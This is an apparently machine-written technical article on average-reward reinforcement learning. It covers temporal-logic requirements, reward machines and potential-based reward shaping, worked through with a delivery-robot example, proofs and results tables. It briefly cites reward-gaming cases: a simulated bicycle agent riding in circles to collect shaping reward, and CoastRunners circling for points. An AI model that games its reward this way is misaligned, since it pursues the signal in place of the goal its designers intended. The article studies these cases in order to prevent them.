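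The guarantee covers only stationary policies of the combined process. A robot could stay in the left room for one step, then two, then three, and so on, resetting and briefly leaving the room after each stay. It would never settle there, but its gain would be the same as if it had. As with the ever rarer charger trips, events whose frequency falls to zero don't change the average. Differential Q-learning isn't affected, because it learns one value for each action in each combined state and so produces a stationary policy.

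For weakly communicating environments, a run that meets the requirement must also still meet it after any finite stretch is removed from the start. G F charger satisfies this condition, but "visit the charger at least once" doesn't, because the only visit might be in the part removed.

### Experiments with Differential Q-learning

Kazemi and colleagues tested their construction with Differential Q-learning on ten small tasks and compared it with two earlier translations that use discounted Q-learning. Hahn and colleagues' 2019 method turns the requirement into reaching a target state, and Bozkurt and colleagues' 2020 method uses a discount factor that depends on the state.

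In the first experiment, no method could reset the environment to its starting state. The researchers sampled 200 combinations of settings for each method and task, and trained with each for 10 million steps. On many tasks, neither earlier method satisfied the requirement under any combination. The new method satisfied it with probability 1 under some combinations on every task.

The earlier methods were designed for episodes, so in the second experiment the researchers let them restart periodically. All three methods then found optimal policies after hand-tuning. The table shows training times in seconds for six of the tasks.

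| Task | Environment states | Combined states | New method, no restarts | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 16 | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 25 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| windy | 123 | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

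Across all ten tasks, the new method was the fastest on three, tied on one and the slowest on three, including the two largest. Its advantage is that it can learn without restarts, rather than its speed. Kazemi and colleagues see the results as support for average reward in continuing tasks, but they added the reset action and removed the discount factor at the same time. Running discounted Q-learning on the combined process with the reset action would show how much each change contributed.

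All these tasks are small enough for tabular methods. Kazemi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists guarantees for temporal-logic objectives with continuous states and actions as an open problem.

### Satisfying the requirement first, then earning reward

The delivery robot's owner wants deliveries as well as charging. A two-level objective ranks these aims. Among the policies that satisfy the requirement with the highest possible probability, the agent should choose one with the highest average reward.

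If the robot makes k mailroom runs between charger trips, it earns 15k/(5k + 2) per step, which is 2.14 for k = 1, 2.88 for k = 10 and 2.99 for k = 100. Every k satisfies G F charger, and a larger k always earns more, so none is best. The robot can average the full 3 only by making charger trips ever more rarely, which requires it to count without limit. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) had already noted that combining an average-reward target with a requirement of this kind may require infinite memory.

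Ever longer gaps between visits would also drain a real robot's battery. Chatterjee and Doyen studied a stricter condition that prevents this: a running total, such as the battery's charge, must never fall below zero. If any policy can meet both this condition and a recurrence requirement, then a policy with finite memory can. "Infinitely often" doesn't limit the gap between visits, so a designer who needs a limit has to state it separately.

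Kazemi and colleagues' method for the two-level objective comes as close to the best average as the designer wants, using finite memory. Their reward machine has two modes:

- In the normal mode, the agent earns its ordinary reward. At each step, the machine switches to the second mode with a small probability β.
- In the second mode, the machine subtracts enough from every reward to make it worse than any ordinary one. The normal mode returns when the agent makes an accepting transition.

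With β = 1/100, the delivery robot would work normally for about 100 steps at a time and then have a strong incentive to visit the charger. The automaton and the mode can be reset at a penalty, which keeps the combined process communicating. If β is small enough and the reset penalty is large enough, every stationary policy of the combined process that maximises average reward satisfies the requirement with the highest possible probability, and its ordinary reward is within the chosen margin of the best.

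To close the remaining gap, the agent can keep the learned policy while β shrinks towards 0. Kazemi and colleagues' theorem allows any sequence that tends to 0, but β must also shrink slowly enough for the switches to continue. The switches never stop if β is 1/i at step i, but with 1/i² the expected total is fewer than two, so the robot may at some point stop charging for good.

In tests on seven small tasks, every learned policy satisfied the requirement with probability 1 after less than two seconds of training. In a two-state task where only a policy with infinite memory can achieve the best average reward of 1, the agent earned 0.999. The best average in the other six tasks is 0. The agent came within 0.004 of it in five and earned −0.100 in the sixth.

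## Why do potential differences add nothing around a cycle?

Hints added to a reward can favour the wrong cycle, as the bonus of 4 for leaving Home did. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for making progress towards a goal. The agent rode in circles and kept collecting this reward instead of reaching the goal. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), this failure motivated what is now the standard theorem on reward shaping.

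Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this theorem for discounted problems. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, which leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged whatever potentials the designer picks. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the result covers both processes that run forever and processes with an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the process.

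In average-reward problems there is no discount factor, and the added reward becomes

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a state's potential when it arrives and pays the same amount back when it leaves.

### The sum around a cycle

Suppose a cycle passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ and returns to s₀. The added rewards sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each time the cycle visits a state, that state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. This cancellation is called telescoping.

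In the delivery example, let the potential be 10 at the printer and 0 everywhere else.

| Run | Original rewards | Added rewards | Shaped rewards | Total | Cycle mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | 0, 4 | 10, −10 | 10, −6 | 4 | 2 |
| Mailroom | 0, 0, 0, 0, 15 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 15 | 15 | 3 |

The trip to the printer now gives the robot a reward of 10 immediately, but the robot loses that 10 on the way back. The mailroom run still has the higher mean reward. A potential of a million at the printer would leave both means unchanged.

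The departure bonus of 4 did harm because the robot kept it after returning Home. A potential of 4 at all five stops and 0 at Home gives the same bonus for leaving, but subtracts 4 when the robot returns. The rewards are then 4 and 0 on the printer run and 4, 0, 0, 0 and 11 on the mailroom run, so the totals are again 4 and 15. The same fix works for the bicycle. If the potential falls with distance from the goal, riding away subtracts as much reward as riding back adds, so a full circle adds nothing.

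### Random transitions

When transitions are random, a policy may never settle into one cycle. The proof then uses the policy's stationary distribution d(s). If the agent's current state has this distribution, so does its next state. The expected potential is therefore the same before and after a step:

Σₛ d(s) E[Φ(s′)] = Σₛ d(s) Φ(s)

The average added reward per step is the left side minus the right side, so it is zero. Every stationary policy therefore keeps its gain. If a policy has several recurrent classes, each class has its own stationary distribution, and the argument applies to each.

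For example, the robot that tosses a coin at Home spends 2/7 of its steps there and 1/7 at the printer. With a potential of 10 at the printer, the expected added reward is 5 on leaving Home and −10 on leaving the printer. The added reward averages 2/7 × 5 − 1/7 × 10 = 0 per step, so the robot's gain is still 19/7.

*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* calls the stretch between one visit to a recurrent state and the next a loop. A loop's length and route can be random, but the added rewards sum to exactly zero on every loop because it starts and ends in the same state.

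### A bound for any stretch of time

The same cancellation works on a path that doesn't return to its start. After T steps, the added rewards sum to

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Over T steps, the shaping rewards add up to the final state's potential minus the starting state's, which can't be larger in size than the highest potential minus the lowest. Divided by T, this difference goes to zero as T grows. Dai and Walter (2019) use this in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* to show that shaping leaves every policy's average reward unchanged. In the delivery example, the range of the potential is 10, so shaping can change the average reward over the first 100 steps by at most 0.1, and over the first 10,000 steps by at most 0.001.

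The bound holds however the agent chooses its actions, even if it is still learning or never stops changing its behaviour, like the robot whose charger trips keep getting rarer.

The potential can also change over time. According to Bahrpeyma, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that discounted shaping still preserves the optimal policies if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same value that was added when it arrived. Without discounting, the shaping rewards over T steps then add up to the final state's latest potential minus the starting state's original one. If all the potentials stay within fixed limits, the average shaping reward per step again goes to zero as T grows.

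A fixed potential has a finite range if the process has finitely many states, but its range may be infinite if there are infinitely many. Suppose a walking robot's state includes the distance it has travelled, and the designer uses that distance as the potential. The added reward on each step is the distance covered in that step, so a robot that walks steadily collects it forever. The cycle proof still holds, but this robot never completes a cycle because it never returns to an earlier state.

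### Potentials that depend on the action

A designer may want to give advice about actions, such as "choose the mailroom at Home". Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, developed shaping of this kind for average-reward learning. They use a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state, and the added reward is

F = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a)

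where a* is the best action in the next state under the original rewards. Along the optimal policy's path, the agent's next action is always a*, so the terms cancel and that policy keeps its gain.

Other policies may not keep their average reward. Suppose choosing the mailroom at Home has a potential of 10 and every other action has a potential of 0. On a mailroom run, the robot loses 10 when it leaves Home and gets it back when it returns. On a printer run, it loses nothing when it leaves but still gets 10 when it returns, because the best action at Home is the mailroom run. The printer run now earns a total reward of 14 in two steps, an average of 7 per step.

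Jiang and colleagues therefore have the agent correct for the potential instead of maximising the shaped reward. The agent learns values that equal the original ones minus Φ(s, a), and adds Φ(s, a) back before choosing an action. At Home, the original values are 0 for the mailroom and −2 for the printer, while the learned ones are −10 and −2. Adding the potentials back restores the right order. A potential that depends only on the state doesn't need this correction, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state equally.

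### What cancels in discounted problems

With discounting, the added rewards around a cycle usually don't sum to zero. If γ = 0.9 and the printer's potential is 10, the robot receives 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 on the way to the printer and 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 on the way back. The plain sum is −1. An average-reward learner needs the undiscounted form because the discounted terms would subtract 1 from its total reward on every printer run.

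What cancels is the discounted sum along the whole path. Over T steps it equals

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping lowers the value of state s by Φ(s) under every policy. Each action's advantage (its value minus the policy's value in that state) is therefore unchanged, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

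Suppose the robot starts at the printer. If it makes printer runs forever, its added rewards are −10, 9, −10, 9 and so on, and their discounted sum is −10 + 8.1 − 8.1 + … = −10. If it returns Home and then makes only mailroom runs, the added rewards are −10 followed by zeros, which also sum to −10. Because the two sums are equal, the added rewards don't change how the plans compare.

Wiewiora (2003) took the guarantee to mean that no cycle yields a net benefit from shaping. Bahrpeyma warns against the stronger claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. If the printer's potential were −10, the shaping rewards on a loop starting there would be 10 and −9, with a discounted sum of 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. Repeating the loop forever would bring the sum to 10, but every other way of continuing from the printer would also give 10, so the robot would gain nothing by choosing the loop.

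### When an added reward must come from a potential

Designers often write down hints one transition at a time, with no potential in mind. If the hints sum to zero around every cycle of a communicating process, a potential exists that produces them. The proof constructs it:

1. Pick a reference state, such as Home, and set its potential to 0. For any other state s, let Φ(s) be the sum of the added rewards along some path from Home to s.
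2. The choice of path makes no difference. Because the process is communicating, some path leads from s back to Home. Any outward path followed by this return path is a cycle, so its total is zero. All outward paths to s must therefore have the same sum.
3. Now take any transition from s to s′. A path from Home to s, extended by this transition, is a path to s′. So Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + F, which means F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

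Suppose a designer adds 3 and −3 to the two steps of the printer run, and 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4 to the five steps of the mailroom run. The path sums give potentials of 3 at the printer and 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the mailroom stops. The added rewards on the two steps that return Home, −3 and −4, match the potential differences 0 − 3 and 0 − 4.

This is also a practical way to check a larger process. A program can calculate each state's potential by following one path to it from the reference state, then test every remaining transition once, without listing any cycles. The departure bonus fails this test because it gives all five stops a potential of 4, but neither return Home subtracts 4.

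In a deterministic communicating process, potential differences are the only added rewards that leave every policy's gain unchanged. For each cycle that doesn't repeat a state, some policy follows it forever, and that policy's gain changes unless the added rewards on the cycle sum to zero. Any longer cycle splits into these simple ones, so the added rewards must sum to zero on every cycle, and the path construction then gives a potential.

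If a reward change sums to zero on every cycle, it preserves every policy's gain, but this condition is not always necessary when transitions are random. Skalse and colleagues define S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but not the action's expected reward. For example, suppose a corridor is equally likely to be clear or crowded when the robot enters, and the designer adds 1 to the reward if it is clear and −1 if it is crowded. The additions average zero, so no policy's gain changes, but on a cycle through the clear corridor they sum to 1.

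The converse that Ng and colleagues proved for discounted problems assumes that the designer can't rule out any transition, even a jump between distant rooms. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) weakens this assumption by letting the designer know that some transitions are impossible. As long as the remaining possibilities allow for an agent that can control which next state it reaches, potential-based shaping is still the only added reward that is safe for every original reward function. This covers a designer who knows that a robot can move only between neighbouring squares of a grid but doesn't know where the walls are.

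### Potentials as heights

Wiewiora compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states. Without discounting, the added reward for a step is the change in height. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended, whatever the route, so the added rewards sum to zero. Physicists call a force such as gravity conservative because the work it does between two points doesn't depend on the path.

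Jenner and colleagues formalize this analogy by treating states as points on a graph and possible transitions as arrows between them. Potential-based shaping is then the gradient of the potential, and the reward collected along a path is a line integral. Two paths with the same start and end have the same shaping total. With discounting, the paths must also have the same length, because extra steps change the weight on the final potential.

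In vector calculus, the curl tests whether a field is conservative by checking small regions instead of whole loops. The version in *Calculus on MDPs* compares pairs of two-step paths that share a start and an end. If the two paths in every pair have the same total reward, the reward comes from a potential, provided that any two transitions out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later.

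The delivery example doesn't meet this condition. No two different two-step paths in it share both ends. For example, two steps after leaving Home, the robot is back at Home if it chose the printer, but at the second mailroom stop if it chose the mailroom. The curl is therefore zero for any added reward, including the departure bonus, so the local test can't reveal a problem here and a designer has to check whole cycles.

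### Adding a constant to every step

Adding a reward of c to every step adds nc to the total of an n-step cycle, so it isn't a potential difference. But it raises every policy's gain by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An extra 1 per step raises the printer run's mean from 2 to 3 and the mailroom run's from 3 to 4.

The departure bonus, by contrast, adds the same amount to each run instead of to each step, which favours short cycles.

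A designer can combine a constant with a potential:

F = c + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a communicating process, an added reward is a constant plus a potential difference exactly when it has the same mean per step, c, on every cycle. Subtracting c from every step makes the total around each cycle zero, so each state's potential can be defined as the total of what remains along any path to it from a fixed starting state.

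### Which cycles should a check forbid?

In a continuing task, the work itself is a cycle with a positive total reward. Forbidding every such cycle because an agent can repeat it forever would therefore forbid the work, including both delivery runs.

Two narrower checks avoid this mistake. The zero-sum check applies only to the added reward, which must sum to zero around every cycle. The gain check applies to the whole reward. When the best original gain, g*, is subtracted from every step, no cycle's total may be above zero. In the original delivery example, g* is 3, so the printer run totals 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 and the mailroom run totals 15 − 5 × 3 = 0.

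| Change to the rewards | Added total, printer | Added total, mailroom | Total minus 3 per step, printer | Total minus 3 per step, mailroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Potential of 10 at the printer | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Bonus of 4 for leaving Home | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Penalty of 6 at the end of the mailroom run | 0 | −6 | −2 | −6 |

The departure bonus fails both checks. The penalty in the last row passes the gain check even though the printer run becomes the better choice, with a mean of 2 against 1.8. Passing the gain check means that no cycle beats the original best rate, but the right cycle may no longer be the best. To ensure that it is, the mailroom total must also stay at zero.

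The zero-sum check detects the penalty without requiring the designer to know g*, which is usually unknown before the agent has learned the task. However, it also rejects some harmless changes, such as adding a constant to every reward or adding a departure bonus of 3. With the bonus, the mailroom run still earns slightly more per step, 3.6 against 3.5. Neither change alters the best policy here, but the bonus is safe only because of this example's particular rewards.

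If the designer knows g* and the bias values h from the Bellman equation, the gain check doesn't require a list of cycles either. It is enough that every transition satisfies

r − g* + h(s′) − h(s) ≤ 0

Around a cycle, the h terms cancel just as potentials do, so the total of r − g* can't exceed zero. In the original delivery example, the left side is −2 for the transition from Home to the printer and 0 for the other six.

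With random transitions, the gain check should apply to a policy's expected total between visits to a state, because a single lucky cycle can average more than g* without indicating an error. For example, the earlier robot's only run gives a reward of 15 and takes either two or eight steps with equal probability, so its gain is 3. Subtracting 3 per step leaves 15 − 6 = 9 for the short run and 15 − 24 = −9 for the long run, which average to zero. The zero-sum check for potential-based shaping can be applied to individual cycles, because the shaping rewards total zero on every cycle.

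Both checks assume the original reward is correct. In CoastRunners, the reward was the game's own points, so the zero-sum check would have had no added reward to examine. If circling the lagoon earned the most points per step, its average reward would have been g*, and it would have passed the gain check too.

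## What does shaping still change if every policy keeps its gain?

Potential-based shaping can't change which policies have the highest gain, because potential differences cancel around every cycle. But it does change the step-by-step rewards that an agent learns from. Depending on the potential, these rewards can make the better action immediately clear or harder to identify. Shaping also changes the bias, so it can alter the choice between policies with the same gain.

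### The Bellman equation after shaping

Suppose g* and h solve the original Bellman equation:

h(s) + g* = maxₐ [r(s, a) + E[h(s′)]]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract E[Φ(s′)] inside the brackets:

[h(s) − Φ(s)] + g* = maxₐ [r(s, a) + E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + E[h(s′) − Φ(s′)]]

The terms r(s, a) + E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) are the expected shaped reward, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Its solution has the same g*, with h − Φ in place of h. Shaping changes every action's score in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the same actions still score highest.

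For example, a potential of 10 at the printer lowers the printer's value from 1 to −9. Leaving Home for the printer still gives 0 + 10 − 3 − 9 = −2, and leaving for the mailroom still gives 0.

### The ideal potential

If the designer sets Φ = h, the shaped problem has a solution that is zero in every state. In the delivery example, h is 0 at Home, 1 at the printer, and 3, 6, 9 and 12 at the mailroom stops.

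| Step | Original reward | Potential difference | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first four mailroom steps | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Last mailroom step, back to Home | 15 | −12 | 3 |
| Home to printer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Printer to Home | 4 | −1 | 3 |

Every mailroom step now gives a reward of 3, which is the best gain. Leaving for the printer gives only 1, and the difference of 2 is the amount a printer run loses. A robot that looks only at its next reward would choose correctly at Home, even though the original reward for that choice arrives five steps later.

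A designer who knows h has already solved the task, so the potentials used in practice are guesses at h, often based on the distance to a goal.

### How low can a potential bring the highest reward?

With Φ = h, no step in the delivery example pays more than 3. No other potential could bring the highest reward any lower. The argument has two steps:

1. For any potential, let M be the highest expected shaped reward of any action in any state. No policy can average more than M per step. Because shaping leaves every gain unchanged, g* is at most M.
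2. If Φ = h, the Bellman equation says that r(s, a) + E[h(s′)] − h(s) is at most g* for every action, so M equals g*.

In a weakly communicating process, therefore,

g* = min over Φ of max over s, a of [r(s, a) + E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)]

This formula is a case of duality in linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) credits Manne with first writing the average-reward problem in this form in 1960. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a pair of programs with the same optimal value.

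In one linear program, the variables x(s, a) are the long-run fractions of steps that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The fractions must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The program maximises the average reward, Σ r(s, a) x(s, a). In the delivery example, the solution gives 1/5 to each of the five mailroom steps, for an average of 15/5 = 3. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows how to get the policy from the solution by dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state.

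The other program, called the dual, looks for the smallest number ρ for which some set of state values Φ satisfies

ρ + Φ(s) ≥ r(s, a) + E[Φ(s′)]

for every action in every state. Moving Φ(s) to the right-hand side turns this into the condition that no expected shaped reward exceeds ρ.

Even a rough potential therefore gives an upper limit on any policy's average reward. Suppose a designer guesses potentials of 2, 4, 6 and 8 at the mailroom stops and 0 elsewhere. The shaped rewards are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 on the mailroom run and 0 and 4 on the printer run, so no policy can average more than 7 per step. The original rewards give a looser limit of 15.

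A potential function can minimize the highest shaped reward without being useful for choosing the next step. With the ideal potentials at the other states, any potential from 1 to 3 at the printer keeps the highest shaped reward at 3. If the printer's potential is 3, the shaped reward is 3 for leaving for the printer and 1 for returning. The first step of each run then has the same shaped reward, so the robot has to look further ahead to tell the runs apart.

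### How shaping changes the bias

The proofs by Dai and Walter and by Jiang and colleagues concern gain. The effect on the centred bias can be derived from its definition as the long-run average of the running totals, after subtracting the gain from each reward. Shaping adds Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the running total after T steps. Averaged over time, Φ(s_T) becomes the policy's average potential, Σ d(s)Φ(s), where d is its stationary distribution. For a policy with a single recurrent class, this gives

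shaped bias at s = original bias at s − Φ(s) + the policy's average potential

Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every policy's bias at state s and adds the policy's average potential. That average can differ between policies, so shaping can change which of two policies has the higher bias. In Mahadevan's three-state process, an agent at A can go to B and back, earning a reward of 2 on the way out, or to C and back, earning 2 on the way back. Both policies have a gain of 1, and going to B has the higher bias. If C has a potential of 4 and the other states have a potential of 0, going to C has the higher bias after shaping.

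| Policy at A | Shaped rewards from A | Average potential | Original bias at A | Shaped bias at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to C | 4, −2, 4, −2, … | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

An agent that learns a bias-optimal policy from the shaped rewards would go to C, although it would then collect less of the original reward early on. Any potential above 2 at C has this effect.

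Shaping can't change the comparison between two policies that end up in the same cycle, because both policies have the same average potential. For example, the robot that dawdles at the printer before starting its mailroom runs still falls 27 behind one that leaves at once.

Discounted shaping lowers a state's value by the same amount under every policy, so it doesn't cause this problem. The factor γ in γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) removes a fraction 1 − γ of the next state's potential on each step. As γ approaches 1, the discounted sum of these reductions approaches the policy's average potential, which is the extra term in the formula for the shaped bias.

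The change matters only if the designer cares about bias as well as gain. Mahadevan (1996), in *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies*, gives the example of a queueing task in which a bias-optimal method used the queue much more efficiently than a method that considered only gain. A designer who wants both shaping and bias optimality can learn with shaped rewards and then compare the gain-optimal policies using the original rewards.

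### Advice about actions

Jiang and colleagues described their method, which uses action potentials Φ(s, a), as the first shaping framework for average reward. Dai and Walter's 2019 proof for state potentials came earlier, but they used it to study how hard tasks are to learn. Later work on average-reward shaping seems scarce. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* repeats the 2019 results, and Bahrpeyma's 2026 review doesn't examine the average-reward setting.

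Let Q*(s, a) be the original value of each action under the average-reward Bellman equation. Jiang and colleagues' theorem says that Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a) solves a modified equation with the shaped rewards. The proof goes as follows:

1. Under the optimal policy, the potentials cancel along the agent's path, so the policy's gain is still g*.
2. Subtracting Φ(s, a) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q* gives an equation for Q* − Φ that contains the shaped reward and the same g*.
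3. The best next action in this equation is the one with the highest sum of learned value and potential, because that sum equals Q*.

The agent must therefore add the potential back before choosing its own actions, and this correction is easy to get wrong. An earlier discounted method learned its potential during training from whatever advice the designer supplied. It was meant to work without the correction if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can lead to a suboptimal policy, because the potential doesn't stay at zero. Once the method was corrected, good advice no longer sped up learning. The paper's alternative pushes the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the push to zero.

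Jiang and colleagues' theorem identifies the right values but doesn't prove that a learning algorithm will find them. The paper calls the solution unique, although adding a constant to every value gives another solution that leads to the same choices. The shaping reward also depends on the best next action. The agent doesn't know which action that is, so it uses the best one according to its current estimates.

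### Turning a formula into a potential

Choosing potentials by hand requires some idea of how large the rewards are. Jiang and colleagues let the designer write a temporal-logic formula instead, such as "always keep the person in view" for a cleaning robot. The formula is only advice, so the best policy may violate it.

A program combines the robot's decision process with an automaton that checks the formula. It then finds every state-action pair from which the robot can guarantee it will never violate the formula. These pairs get a constant potential, such as 1, and all others get a lower one, such as minus the distance to the nearest safe state. A robot that can see the person may still be in an unsafe state if the person could step into a side room and disappear from view, so the potential drops before the robot breaks the rule.

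The researchers compared this method with ordinary R-learning and with shielding, which forbids any action that could violate the formula. They used three continuing tasks:

- **Sweeping.** A robot cleaned a building where dirt kept appearing, moving up to three cells per step. In one version its advice was to stay in the kitchen, and in the other to keep a person in view.
- **Cart-pole.** A cart earned 1 per step while it balanced a pole and stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. The task didn't end if the pole fell, so the agent had to learn to swing it back up.
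- **Grid world.** An agent on a 6 × 6 grid earned 100 for reaching a target cell and then jumped to a random cell. Its advice was to move only down or right.

When the advice was correct, shielding did well from the start in the kitchen, and shaping soon caught up. Both learned much faster than R-learning. When dirt appeared only near the person, shielding did best. The other two methods kept taking some random actions throughout training, and losing sight of the person substantially reduced their reward. On cart-pole, R-learning failed to keep the cart in range in most trials, while shaping and shielding did much better.

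The researchers then changed each task or its advice so that following the advice was no longer the best policy.

| Advice | What made it wrong | Shielding | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | Parts of the corridor also got dirty | Never discovered the dirt in the corridor | Learned to sweep the corridor too |
| Keep the person in view | Sweeping the corridor paid more than following the person into a room | Failed to learn the best policy | Beat R-learning early in training |
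| Keep the cart within 2 units of the centre | The cart earned reward up to 2.4 units away | Earned less than shaping | Earned more than shielding |
| Move only down or right | A wall blocked some of these routes | Never reached the best average reward | Learned faster than R-learning |

With shielding, the agent could not recover because it could never try the better actions. In the grid world, the potential built from the formula worked about as well as a hand-made one based on distance to the target.

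The wrong advice in these tests was still often useful. The kitchen did need cleaning, and down and right were usually good directions. Jiang and colleagues leave deliberately harmful advice to future work, so the results don't show how much training time such advice would waste.

### Shaping as a choice of initial values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that starts with the potential added to its initial values. Bahrpeyma notes that the proof covers discounted Q-learning with a table. The two agents also behave identically if adding a constant to every action's value in a state doesn't affect their choices, as is the case for greedy choice, with or without occasional random actions.

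The same algebra works for Differential Q-learning. With shaping, its TD error is

r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − ĝ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which equals

r − ĝ + maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The second expression is the unshaped error for a table with Φ added to every value. If the two agents start with the same ĝ, they make the same changes to their values and to ĝ. The equivalence doesn't carry over directly to RVI Q-learning, which computes its gain estimate from the table and would therefore subtract different amounts in the two cases.

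Action potentials give the same result if the agent adds them back when choosing. If the agent stores its values in a table, Jiang and colleagues' form of shaping is then equivalent to starting each action's value at its potential. Wrong advice therefore gives the agent wrong starting values, which it can correct as long as it keeps trying other actions. The equivalence doesn't hold in general for neural networks, where changing the value of one state also changes the values of others.

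### When does shaping speed up learning?

Even the ideal potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Suppose the delivery robot uses Φ = h, starts with every estimate at 0 and never explores. If it chooses the printer first, the shaped reward of 1 raises that action's value above 0. The robot then keeps choosing the printer and never finds out that leaving for the mailroom gives 3. If ĝ starts at 3 instead, the first step towards the printer has a TD error of 1 − 3 = −2, so the action's value falls below 0 and the robot tries the mailroom next.

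Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with discounting. They used the optimal values as the potential for an agent crossing a 25 × 25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its initial values were 0, but failed to learn within 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. If initial values are too high, the agent has to try every action, often several times, before it can recognise the best one. If they are too low, the first mediocre action it tries looks better than everything else.

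One way to match shaped rewards to the initial values is to add a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. With discounting, this changes the reward for a step between such states by −(1 − γ)c, so a suitable c can produce the match. In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1, the agent did best with the constant that cancelled this reward. Adding a constant has no effect in average-reward learning, because it cancels out of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The designer has to adjust the initial values or the initial gain estimate instead.

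Dai and Walter studied how much shaping can help an agent that explores systematically. They analysed UCRL2, an algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer that acts on the most favourable model that fits its data. They measured a task's difficulty by its maximum expected hitting cost. The expected hitting cost from one state to another is the expected total by which rewards on the way fall short of the highest possible reward, using the route that minimises this shortfall. The maximum is the largest such value over all pairs of states. The bound on how much reward UCRL2 loses while learning grows with this maximum.

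In an example from Dai and Walter, an agent earns 0.89 per step in one state and 0.9 in the other. Trying to switch states succeeds 5% of the time and doesn't change the immediate reward, so the agent can't tell from that reward when to switch. Giving the better state a potential of 0.1 changes the expected reward for trying to switch to 0.895 in both states, which is more than the agent earns by staying in the worse state but less than it earns by staying in the better one. But the maximum hitting cost falls only from 2.2 to 2.1. Dai and Walter proved that, when this cost is finite and the best gain is below the highest possible reward, shaping can at most halve or double it.

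In the delivery example, where the highest reward is 15, the ideal potential lowers the cost from 71 to 62. The factor-of-two limit assumes that the agent's upper bound on rewards stays the same. If the robot also knew that no shaped reward exceeds 3, the cost would be only 2, but its designer would need to know g* to supply that bound. The result also covers only algorithms like UCRL2, and Dai and Walter suggest that shaping may help others more. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up agents that learn a model.

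Evidence from neural networks is mixed. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained PPO on two small navigation tasks. The agent had to find a gap in a wall in one task and in a line of lava in the other. It could see only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest open path. The table shows the average success rate over all of training, with ten runs per entry.

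| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
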